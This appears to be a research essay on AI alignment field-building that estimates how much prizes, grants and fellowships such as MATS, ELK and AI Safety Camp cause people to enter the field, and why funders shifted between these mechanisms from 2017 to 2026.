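A square can't be negative, so a small step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. It usually moves the student closer, which can pass on traits that appear nowhere in the numbers. If the student starts as a different model, its outputs respond differently and the guarantee no longer holds. The fellows also found in practice that the trait passed only between models that shared a base.

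## How much of the result the money caused

Prizes, grants and fellowships reach different kinds of people, whose careers would probably differ even without the money. ELK entrants worked unpaid, and MATS favours applicants who already know the field. Of the early alumni MATS surveyed, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. When MATS asked participants in winter 2023–24 what they might otherwise have been doing, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% mentioned a job at a technology company outside alignment. People this committed may stay in the field even if nobody pays them to enter it, so a high retention rate may only mean that a programme selected its participants well.

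Programmes also have a reason to publicise their successes. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety fellowships and training programmes found that only two gave the response rate for the surveys they based their results on, and only one gave its full cost per outcome. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group.

### One researcher, several funders

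Sam Marks won his ELK prize in early 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's first round of judging. MATS's *Sam Marks* lists him in its cohort that summer. He was also a doctoral student at Harvard and later, according to his Harvard web page, a postdoctoral researcher at Northeastern University. At least four institutions therefore supported him before he joined Anthropic.

ARC can reasonably list Marks as a newcomer who won its contest and stayed, and MATS can list him as an alumnus who stayed, so adding the two lists together counts him twice. How much credit each programme deserves depends on what he would have done without it, which isn't clear from the public record. The table shows how the possibilities differ.

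| What Marks needed | Researchers lost without the contest | Researchers lost without MATS | Sum | Researchers lost without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither programme | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the contest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only MATS | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both programmes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Either one of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Marks needed both the ARC prize and MATS to enter the field, each programme is right to count him, but adding their counts includes him twice. If either would have been enough, neither programme should count him, although together they brought him in. In both cases the Shapley value, which one ELK winner used to share a prize, would give each programme half the credit. He may well have needed both, because the MATS mentors that summer included people from ARC, so a prize from ARC could have helped his application.

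Elliott Thornley won his contest prize in 2023. The University of Oxford's page *Elliott Thornley* lists him as a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety that year.

Both programmes can also claim credit for much of the same work. Thornley's winning entry for the AI Alignment Awards was about the shutdown problem, and the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* lists his October 2023 draft, *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, in its fellowship news. The entry and the draft differ but clearly belong to one project. The fellowship was full time and overlapped with the contest, so it may have paid for many of the hours that the contest later rewarded. The contest may also have drawn him to the shutdown problem, since his first paper from the fellowship was about coherence theorems. Oxford and then MIT paid him afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Elliott Thornley*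 gives MIT as his employer and the shutdown problem as his main focus so far.

If ARC, MATS, the AI Alignment Awards and the Center for AI Safety each claim credit for one researcher who stayed in the field, they count two people as four successes. The figure of about $100,000 in prize money for each clear newcomer who stayed is calculated by giving the contests full credit for both people.

Fellowships often share alumni. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reviewed 647 alumni profiles and found that 139 people (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. If every fellowship counted all its alumni, these 647 people would be counted at least 786 times. The true overlap is probably larger, because people often leave less selective programmes off their profiles and the data don't cover prizes or grants. A second fellowship isn't necessarily wasteful, since some newcomers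 may need six months of support where others need three, but in that case neither programme should take full credit for the person's move into alignment.

### What recipients say

After the AI Alignment Prize ended, one observer could not find a winner who worked full-time on something other than alignment. As far as the observer could tell, every winner either already worked on alignment or had financial support that let them concentrate on it. The observer, who had a job, hadn't entered because a competitive entry seemed likely to take about a month.

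In a reply to Mowshowitz and Slepnev's announcement, Alexander Turner wrote that he had developed his winning idea in his spare time, alongside coursework and other research. He had no research funding during the school year and spent part of his time as a teaching assistant. So the observer was wrong about at least one winner. But Turner's reply is weak evidence that the prize caused his work. His application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI had already given him a reason to develop the idea, and he thought of its core within an hour of starting on the problem.

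Vanessa Kosoy's testimony is better evidence that the prize made a difference. Kosoy thought the essay setting out the learning-theoretic research agenda would probably not have been written without the prize, or would have come much later. Kosoy was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but felt that an essay about research plans would suit this contest. Other mathematicians have since joined the agenda, so prompting the essay may be one of the most valuable things the prize did. The prize probably did much to get the essay written, but it had almost no effect on Kosoy's career, since Kosoy already worked at MIRI.

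One participant in the discussion proposed subtracting from the prize any salary or grant the winner had already received for the work. That would send more of the money to people in Turner's position, but Kosoy might then have had less reason to write the essay. Another participant defended paying established researchers at first. If a few exceptional people produce most of the good research, they may need more than a year of reliable prizes before they decide to learn a new subject. The AI Alignment Prize lasted about a year, so it did not test this idea fairly.

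Fellows also credit their programmes generously. In the 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Combining the two answers hides how many people chose "probably". Another 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Measuring additionality by whether someone is in the field two years later misses the benefit of earlier publication.

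In a later survey by MATS, 32 alumni credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The last three mainly help a fellow get hired. If the employer would otherwise have chosen someone equally good, the field has gained no one, though the employer may still have saved time on recruitment. This is less of a worry with established academics from other fields, because an economist who works on alignment from a permanent university post doesn't take a job from another alignment researcher.

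Two programmes have tried to estimate how many people would not have entered alignment without them. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams with a mentor for a few weeks. It commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, two of whose directors had attended the camp. In the assessment, Holton and Yagudin traced 101 participants from three camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI beforehand and later published something beyond their camp project. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields. That left eight people, or 7.9% of those traced, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

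Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps. Only 24 of 249 answered, and four of those called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else, the rate was 1.6% of all participants. They settled on an estimate of 5% to 10%, but warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested and might have entered the field anyway.

The organisers of a large introductory course on alignment made a similar estimate for their 2022 participants. At the start, 18 were working on AI safety. Two years later 123 were, nearly all of them full time. From participants' earlier career plans and later survey answers, the organisers estimated that only 20 of the 105 who had moved would not have moved without the course, an additionality of 19%. This is the organisers' own estimate, but it is far below the 100% implied by a list of successful alumni.

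### Following the people who just missed

Suppose a funder ranks 300 applicants and can pay for 100. The people ranked 95th and 105th are probably about equally promising, but only one gets the money. A researcher can therefore compare the later careers of people just above and just below the cut-off. If few of them know exactly where the line will fall, the people just below it show roughly what would have happened without the money:

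additionality = (share of recipients who stay − share of near misses who stay) ÷ share of recipients who stay

If 60% of recipients and 42% of applicants who narrowly missed out are still in the field two years later, the additionality (the share of the result the money caused) is (60 − 42) ÷ 60, or 30%.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, made this comparison for junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. They identified 561 who narrowly won a major grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average, and 623 who narrowly missed one. Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including publications, citations and the standing of their institutions.

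Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points. So the grants did keep some people in the field, but most of the winners who stayed would have stayed anyway. The near misses who remained did slightly better work than the winners. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. Wang and colleagues checked whether this was only because the weaker near misses had left. They removed enough of the least successful winners to make the dropout rates equal, and the near misses still did better.

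All these scientists already worked in biomedicine. A physicist who narrowly misses an alignment grant can continue in physics, so the money might matter more for whether that person stays in alignment.

The closest comparison for fellowships comes from *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2023), a study of people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. Heggeness and colleagues matched fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. They had considered comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off, but NIH staff often passed over well-scored applications and funded others that suited an institute's priorities. A fellowship raised the chance of winning a later NIH research award by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points, and of winning a major independent grant by 2.6 to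 4.6 points.

No alignment programme appears to have published a near-miss study. MATS has the records for one, but mentors make the final choice, which would cause the same difficulty as with the NIH fellowships. The earlier screening by score has a clear cut-off, but according to the MATS analysis of its summer 2026 admissions, mentors almost never chose people who had barely passed it. Nearly all applicants just above the cut-off were therefore rejected too, so comparing them with those just below it would reveal little about the fellowship's effect.

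It would be better to compare the last people to receive offers with the 63 whom MATS put on its waiting list. One cohort is probably too small. With 60 people in each group, and about half of each staying in the field, the margin of error on the difference would be about 18 percentage points. Five cohorts would reduce it to about 8. Researchers would also have to allow for people on the waiting list who reapply or join another fellowship, since the study would then compare MATS with the next-best programme instead of with no support.

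Ryan Kidd of MATS has objected to a more rigorous test that would allocate places by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want to work with the strongest applicants, so a lottery might drive some away. It would also take 6 to 18 months to show results, and Kidd thinks very capable AI may be only a few years off. These are good reasons not to run a lottery, but they don't apply to tracking past applicants, which would leave admissions unchanged.

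Kidd also points out that MATS aims mainly to get people into the field faster. A near-miss study could measure this by recording how long each person took to find a first alignment job. It would give less information about the strongest fellows, who may do most of the important work and are also the most likely to have found another way into the field.

Willing organisers can allocate places by lottery. Athey and Palikot (2026), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women in Technology*, randomly allocated places on two oversubscribed programmes in Poland. One paired women with a senior mentor for four months, and the other was an online programme called Challenges that cost $15 per participant. A year later, mentoring had raised employment in technology by 15 percentage points and Challenges by 11. Ordinary technology jobs are much easier to find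 than alignment jobs, so the size of these effects may not carry over. But the results suggest that a cheap programme need not have low additionality.

### What one added researcher costs

The cost of bringing one more lasting researcher into alignment is

cost per added researcher = total cost ÷ (recipients × share who stay × additionality)

The total should include experts' time. One participant in the discussion of the AI Alignment Prize still thought the prize was a good use of money, but said the time it took mattered more than the money. Mentors' hours at MATS are even easier to overlook, because they don't appear in the budget. The table uses invented figures to compare a contest with a fellowship.

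| | Contest | Fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 20 winners | 20 fellows |
| Payments and running costs | $100,000 | $800,000 |
| Experts' time | 400 hours of judging | 1,200 hours of mentoring |
| Cost of that time at $200 an hour | $80,000 | $240,000 |
| Total cost | $180,000 | $1,040,000 |
| Share who stay | 20% | 50% |
| Additionality | 10% | 40% |
| Researchers added | 0.4 | 4 |
| Cost per added researcher | $450,000 | $260,000 |

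The judges spend two hours on each of 200 entries, and each fellow gets five hours a week from a mentor for 12 weeks. The contest costs less than a fifth as much as the fellowship in total, but it costs more for each researcher who would not have joined the field otherwise. If researchers who would have joined anyway are also counted, the contest is cheaper, at $45,000 for each winner who stays compared with $104,000 for each fellow who stays.

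The contest breaks even when its additionality is 45 ÷ 104, or about 43%, of the fellowship's. If the fellowship's additionality is 40%, the contest breaks even at about 17%, or at 12.5% if experts' time is treated as free. Counting that time favors the fellowship in this example, because the contest's judges have to read many entries for every researcher it adds. Nobody has measured the additionality of a real alignment contest or fellowship precisely enough to tell 10% from 17%.

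The formula also leaves out entrants who don't win. Suppose one of the 180 losing entrants joins the field because of the contest, as may have happened with the ELK entrant's friend who moved to Berkeley. The contest then adds 1.4 researchers at about $129,000 each, half the cost of the fellowship. A funder who follows only the winners could badly underestimate a contest.

Holton and Yagudin applied a similar formula to AI Safety Camp. They assumed 100 participants a year, a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 and their conversion rate of 5% to 10%, which combines retention with additionality. Their central estimates were $12,000 and $30,000 per added researcher, within a full range of $6,000 to $60,000. With the larger budget and the survey's most pessimistic rate of 1.6%, the cost would be about $188,000.

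The NIH fellowships look far more expensive. An award cost about $49,000 on average in 2008. Dividing that by the increase of 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points gives roughly $1.1 million to $1.9 million for each additional scientist who won a major independent grant, or more if fellows held awards for several years. But winning a major grant is much harder than producing the single publication that could count as success for the camp. The NIH estimate also subtracts what similar unsuccessful applicants achieved, while Holton and Yagudin had to judge from people's careers whether the camp had made a difference.

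In a 2023 model, the Center for AI Safety tried to compare a contest directly with grants. It measured benefits in research years, adjusted for the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance. It estimated that a $65,000 contest to detect hidden triggers in AI models produced 390 adjusted years per $1 million, compared with 170 for paying a talented scientist $500,000 to work on the same topic for a year and 35 for supporting a doctoral student for five years.

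The contest did better largely because it cost only about $300 per participant. The Center assumed, without measuring it, that the contest would shift 2% of the later research of the scientists, professors and doctoral students who took part. In the model, a grant's benefits were also assumed to end when the money did, so a grant could never produce a researcher who stayed in the field. If the scientist who received the grant worked on the topic for one more year with someone else's funding, the grant would produce about 340 research years per $1 million, and most of the contest's advantage would disappear.

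## Why funders moved between prizes, grants and fellowships

Funders have seldom published a cost comparison when they switched between prizes, grants and fellowships. Most explained the change in a few sentences of an announcement or in replies to readers, and some gave no reason. Any explanation therefore has to rely partly on the timing of their decisions and their circumstances at the time.

### The end of the AI Alignment Prize

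In early 2018, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano declared the first round of their AI alignment prize a success and opened a second (*AI alignment prize winners and next round*). A year later, Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize. They said participation had slowed from round to round and the prize was not worth continuing "in its current form".

When readers asked for more detail, Slepnev said he thought novelty had attracted many of the early entrants, and he had no good ideas for making the prize grow. The organisers could have offered more money, but he doubted that anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and he expected ten times as much to attract mostly bad entries. He thought prestige was a stronger incentive, but it depended on the number of entrants, so each weak round would make the next one weaker. He suggested closing the prize, and the other organisers agreed.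 His main reason was that he didn't enjoy working on something that wasn't growing, even for an important cause.

*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a summary on LessWrong, lists lack of prestige and the time required of organisers as two bottlenecks for the prize.

While reading replies to the closing announcement, Slepnev also came to think that money would do more good if it brought new people into the field. He thanked a reader for the idea, which came too late to have caused the decision to stop.

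Some readers thought the organisers had given up too soon. One pointed out that they could have continued until a round produced nothing worth a prize, then cancelled with very little loss. Another wanted funders to commit to prizes well in advance, so that researchers could start work that takes six months to develop, confident that a prize would still be available. The same reader admitted that this would require a lot of both money and trust.

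Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one who later searched his posts could not find the write-up. So the next funders to try contests had little to learn from except a page of comments.

### The contests of 2022 and 2023

Prizes came back in 2022, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used one to look for staff. The FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was instead looking for ways to give away very large sums. That September it offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its mind about the future of AI.

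Beckstead gave two reasons for the prize in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. The fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgements that he thought others had not examined closely enough, and improving those judgements could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars. The fund also wanted "bold and decisive tests" of prizes as a method of philanthropy.

The prize had unusually exact thresholds for winning. The fund thought that if AI able to replace human workers arrived by 2070, there was a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential. Anyone whose published analysis moved that estimate down to 7% or up to 35% would win $500,000, and larger changes would earn more. Because the fund was judging challenges to its own opinions, it arranged for a panel of forecasters with good track records to look for entries it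 had wrongly rejected.

Entrants could win this contest without any idea how to align an AI, but Beckstead did hope to draw in outsiders. He had heard people argue that experts could easily explain what was wrong with speculation about advanced AI but couldn't be bothered. The prizes would test whether enough money could persuade them to try.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November, about six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it now seemed very unlikely that anyone would pay the prizes. This illustrates a risk of pull funding, since entrants had already done much of the work when the money disappeared, but it isn't evidence about whether large prizes work.

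The collapse also made much larger prizes less likely. When Rethink Priorities studied a giant alignment prize in early autumn 2022, Holden Karnofsky had tentatively expressed interest in spending around $1 billion on one. A note added later calls that "much more questionable". Rethink Priorities also warned that the prize lacked a good question, and that choosing and judging entries would take up the time of alignment researchers who had little to spare. It suggested that very large salaries might be a better use of the money, because a salary buys close to full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of someone's attention.

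Open Philanthropy replaced the Future Fund's contest with a smaller one, the AI Worldviews Contest, because it did not want the time people had already put into their entries to go to waste and wanted to encourage more work of the same kind. The new contest offered $225,000 across six winners, less than half of what the Future Fund would have paid for a single entry that greatly changed its opinion.

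Open Philanthropy's contest drew 135 submissions. The first question from readers in Schukraft (2023), *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, was how far the entries had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Jason Schukraft, who announced the results, replied that readers shouldn't assume the winning entries had moved even the judges' opinions "a ton". The judges had wanted the best challenges to their views, whether or not they agreed with them. Mowshowitz, now a reader rather than an organiser, feared that nearly all the effort would be wasted. The judges had said that they did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, but they had not said which arguments they found useful.

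Open Philanthropy gave its largest award, $75,000, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament held in 2022, although nobody had submitted that work for a prize. Schukraft called the tournament the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views on AI. A funder can evidently reward good work afterwards without holding a contest, provided that someone on its staff notices the work.

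Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the AI Alignment Awards, which came much closer to trying to recruit people from other fields. The organisers said their main target audience was people who had never done alignment research. They hoped to find promising researchers, draw attention to two neglected problems and make some progress on them. They said they were unsure the contests would work, and thought that at worst they could distract and confuse people. An early version of the rules allowed for up to $500,000 in second-round prizes, several times what the organisers eventually paid.

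Neither AI Alignment Awards nor the AI Worldviews Contest seems to have had a second edition. When AI Alignment Awards published its winners in July 2023, one reader asked when the next competition would be, but there is no public sign of one. The organisers of both contests seem never to have explained why they stopped. Open Philanthropy may not have repeated the AI Worldviews Contest because it was originally meant to help the Future Fund's entrants, which only needed to be done once.

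Open Philanthropy relied mainly on grants throughout, rather than trying prizes and then moving back to grants. Its two contests and the separate award cost about $375,000, while in December 2022 alone it recommended $6.3 million in grants to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Other organisers continued to use prizes for recruitment. ALTER, a small research organisation, offered $50,000 for the best contribution by October 2023 to the learning-theoretic agenda, the subject of Vanessa Kosoy's prizewinning essay. Winners might also be offered a research job, so the prize resembled a job advertisement with a work test, except that the best applicant would be paid even without joining.

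### OpenAI's move away from choosing its own grantees

OpenAI based its 2023 grants on the belief that alignment was a tractable machine-learning problem to which newcomers could contribute quickly. Its announcement names Leopold Aschenbrenner as a contributor, and he had helped write the Future Fund's prize announcement a year earlier. At least one person therefore moved from an ambitious test of prizes to an ambitious grant programme, although he has not publicly compared the two.

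In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK's Alignment Project. It no longer chose the recipients, as it had for its 2023 grants, but it was probably spending more of its own money on outside alignment research than before, because Eric Schmidt's organisation had paid for perhaps half or more of those grants.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains why the company wanted to fund outsiders. AI companies have an advantage in research that requires the newest models and a lot of computing power, but not in many other kinds of useful work. OpenAI also wanted other people to be working from different assumptions, in case today's main methods don't scale as researchers expect or a breakthrough changes the nature of the problem. This is a better argument for paying economists and philosophers than the one from 2023.

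The company also said it had chosen this fund because UK AISI already had partners, a working selection process and a large pool of proposals that experts had reviewed. OpenAI's money would pay for more of the projects that had already passed review, without creating a new process or influencing the existing one.

The loss of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 probably mattered, although OpenAI did not mention its own staff. Without that team, the company would have had to find other alignment researchers to read thousands of proposals. This is an inference from the timing, but it fits the reasons OpenAI gave, since a company short of reviewers would value another funder's reviewers.

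Other closures at OpenAI explain less about the Safety Fellowship it announced in April 2026 than critics sometimes suggest. The Next Web presents a series of them as the background to the fellowship, and describes the mission alignment team, which closed that February, as the successor to Superalignment. But Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the team had seven members and existed to promote the company's mission of making sure AI benefits everyone, so closing it would have removed few people who could judge a technical proposal. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports, records the end of the Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks. That team closed in August, four months after the fellowship was announced, so its closure can't have been the reason for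 the fellowship.

OpenAI said the fellowship was meant to support independent research and develop "the next generation of talent". The company may well have timed the announcement to answer the *New Yorker* article published a few hours earlier, but it is much less likely to have created the programme for that reason. The announcement already included dates, mentors and desks at Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley. These arrangements would have taken longer than a few hours to make.

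As with the UK grant, another organisation does some of the administrative work and the researchers stay outside the company. A later OpenAI programme followed a similar pattern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate the safety of its AI, but the pilot appeared to be much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026). The programme is meant for evaluation, not for training newcomers, but it suggests that OpenAI finds it easier to pay outsiders than to give them internal access.

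### Fellowships as a way to hire

The steadiest change of the period was the growth of fellowships, including Anthropic's, which soon outgrew its planned pilot. A fellowship lets an employer watch someone choose experiments, deal with failures and respond to criticism for four months before making an offer, while a contest entry provides only a few pages to judge. Fellowships also give newcomers without contacts the direct working experience that employers trust most.

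Hiring is unlikely to be Anthropic's only reason, because the programme would be an expensive way to do it. At about $125,000 per fellow, with 35% of fellows joining the company, the direct cost is

$125,000 ÷ 0.35 ≈ $357,000 per hire

before counting mentors' time. The company also gets the fellows' research. At OpenAI's residency, where nearly everyone who performs well gets an offer, the same sum comes to little more than the $105,000 salary. That residency is much more clearly a recruitment programme.

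Companies have also begun to use short placements for senior people. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new Anthropic Residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. A professor who can't leave a university permanently might accept a six-week placement. The map is for people outside the usual hiring routes, and most of the programmes on it explicitly don't require a doctorate or publications in machine learning.

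The same growth gives senior researchers more influence over what newcomers work on. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects on offer at MATS, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and Pivotal, and describes each as a mentor's bet on a research direction. An open prize lets entrants choose their own direction within the stated question. More places have not made entry easy, as Garg had spent several months applying for short research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success.

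Fellowships on this scale would have been difficult in 2019, when the field had far fewer mentors. At MATS alone, the number of mentors grew more than tenfold between 2022 and 2026. Many of these mentors presumably entered the field during those years, and some were once fellows themselves. A larger field can train more people, who then make it larger, whereas Slepnev had feared the opposite cycle for his prize.

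### New donors and the return of prizes

In April 2026 the funding platform Manifund announced an essay prize with the question "What systems might manage the coming torrent of funding?" Its organiser, Austin, expected money to come from Anthropic and OpenAI employees selling shares, and from OpenAI's new foundation (*Manifund Essay Prize*, 2026).

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. An essay by Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta, quoted in Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, puts the pledges at $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation when the essay appeared. That is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had ever given away. Only part of the money would go to AI safety, and perhaps very little of that to alignment. But Kim and Mehta estimate that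 only 30 to 60 people in the world do serious grantmaking in AI safety. Fortune reported that Anthropic filed to go public in October, which could make the money available sooner but doesn't guarantee its value.

In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), OscarD argued that prizes would particularly suit donors who own shares in AI companies. Suppose a donor owns $500,000 of these shares and expects them to double in value in three years. The donor can grant $500,000 now, or promise a $1 million prize and pay it from the same shares later. OscarD thinks the gain from waiting could easily be more than twofold. Better AI systems might also help with the judging by then.

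The calculation works only if the shares rise. If they halve, the donor has $250,000 to cover a promise of $1 million, and the entrants are in the same position as the Future Fund's entrants. OscarD recognises the danger and advises donors to pay prizes through a reputable fund with a very low risk of bankruptcy. A donor could also put the full $1 million in safer investments at the start, but would then lose most of the advantage of waiting.

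OscarD also argues that independent judges would reduce, though not remove, the reputational risk of taking money from people who work at AI companies. The same post suggests, perhaps half-jokingly, a $1 billion "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award" to attract publicity, but naming a prize after the heads of two AI companies would undo much of the benefit of independent judges.

Austin replied in August that supporters of prizes underestimate how much work finding good entrants takes. Organisers have to approach people individually, make it easy to take part and give quick feedback. In his experience, a large prize matters much less. Book-review contests on the blog Astral Codex Ten had been very good at finding writers, while he thought Open Philanthropy's high-paying contests on causes and criticism had produced less. He had become more doubtful about essay prizes since the days of the Future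 Fund, but still wanted ambitious prizes of other kinds.

One reader of the Future Fund's announcement had similarly suggested in 2022 that it spend part of the budget on finding people likely to have strong arguments, and invite them to dinner. If Austin is right, a prize saves a funder less time than it seems to, because somebody still has to know which economist or physicist to approach, and a good grantmaker needs much the same knowledge.

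Austin also likes the idea of a trusted panel giving an annual award for the best safety work, with prestige as the main reward. Slepnev had concluded that his own prize lacked prestige. Another reader replied to Austin that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

So far the revival consists mostly of proposals and small contests. Manifund's own prizes were $500 each plus a bonus, and the hidden-trigger contest by Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel paid $50,000. None of the new donors appears to have announced an alignment prize of the size OscarD has in mind.

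### Four explanations

Funders might have switched between prizes, grants and fellowships because they learned what worked, because their budgets grew or shrank, because they were short of judges and mentors, or because of events inside their organisations. The table gives the explanation that best fits each shift.

| Shift | Best explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of the AI Alignment Prize, 2019 | Evidence, in the form of falling entries, plus organisers' time | High, because an organiser said so |
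| The Future Fund's prize and its end, 2022 | Money | High |
| No second edition of the 2023 contests | Unclear | Low |
| OpenAI's grant to the UK fund, 2026 | Loss of its own team, and reviewers available elsewhere | Moderate |
| Growth of fellowships | More mentors and employers' need for staff | Moderate |
| Renewed interest in prizes, 2026 | Money that donors expect to have, and few grantmakers | High for the interest, but few large prizes exist |

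Evidence about results has played a small part in these decisions. Slepnev and Mowshowitz counted entries, which measure interest, and in January 2019 they could not have known that Alexander Turner would spend years in the field. The two-year test for ELK's winners could not be complete before 2024. The Future Fund collapsed less than two months after announcing its contest, and Open Philanthropy had to decide almost at once whether to replace it.

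The amount of funding available explains the rise and fall of large prizes much better than it explains fellowships. MATS roughly doubled its cohort between summer 2022 and the winter of 2023–24, even though FTX failed during that period. If fellowships had depended mainly on available funding, they should have shrunk. MATS might have grown faster with more funding available, but demand for trained people was evidently strong enough for it to grow anyway.

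The shortage of experts has lasted throughout, so it can't by itself explain why funders changed direction. In 2019, organisers stopped running a prize partly because of the time it took. In 2026, OscarD argues that the scarcity of expert time favours starting one, because a prize postpones the judging until AI may be able to share it. Whether this saves expert time depends on how good the AI judges are and how many people the organisers have to phone in the meantime.
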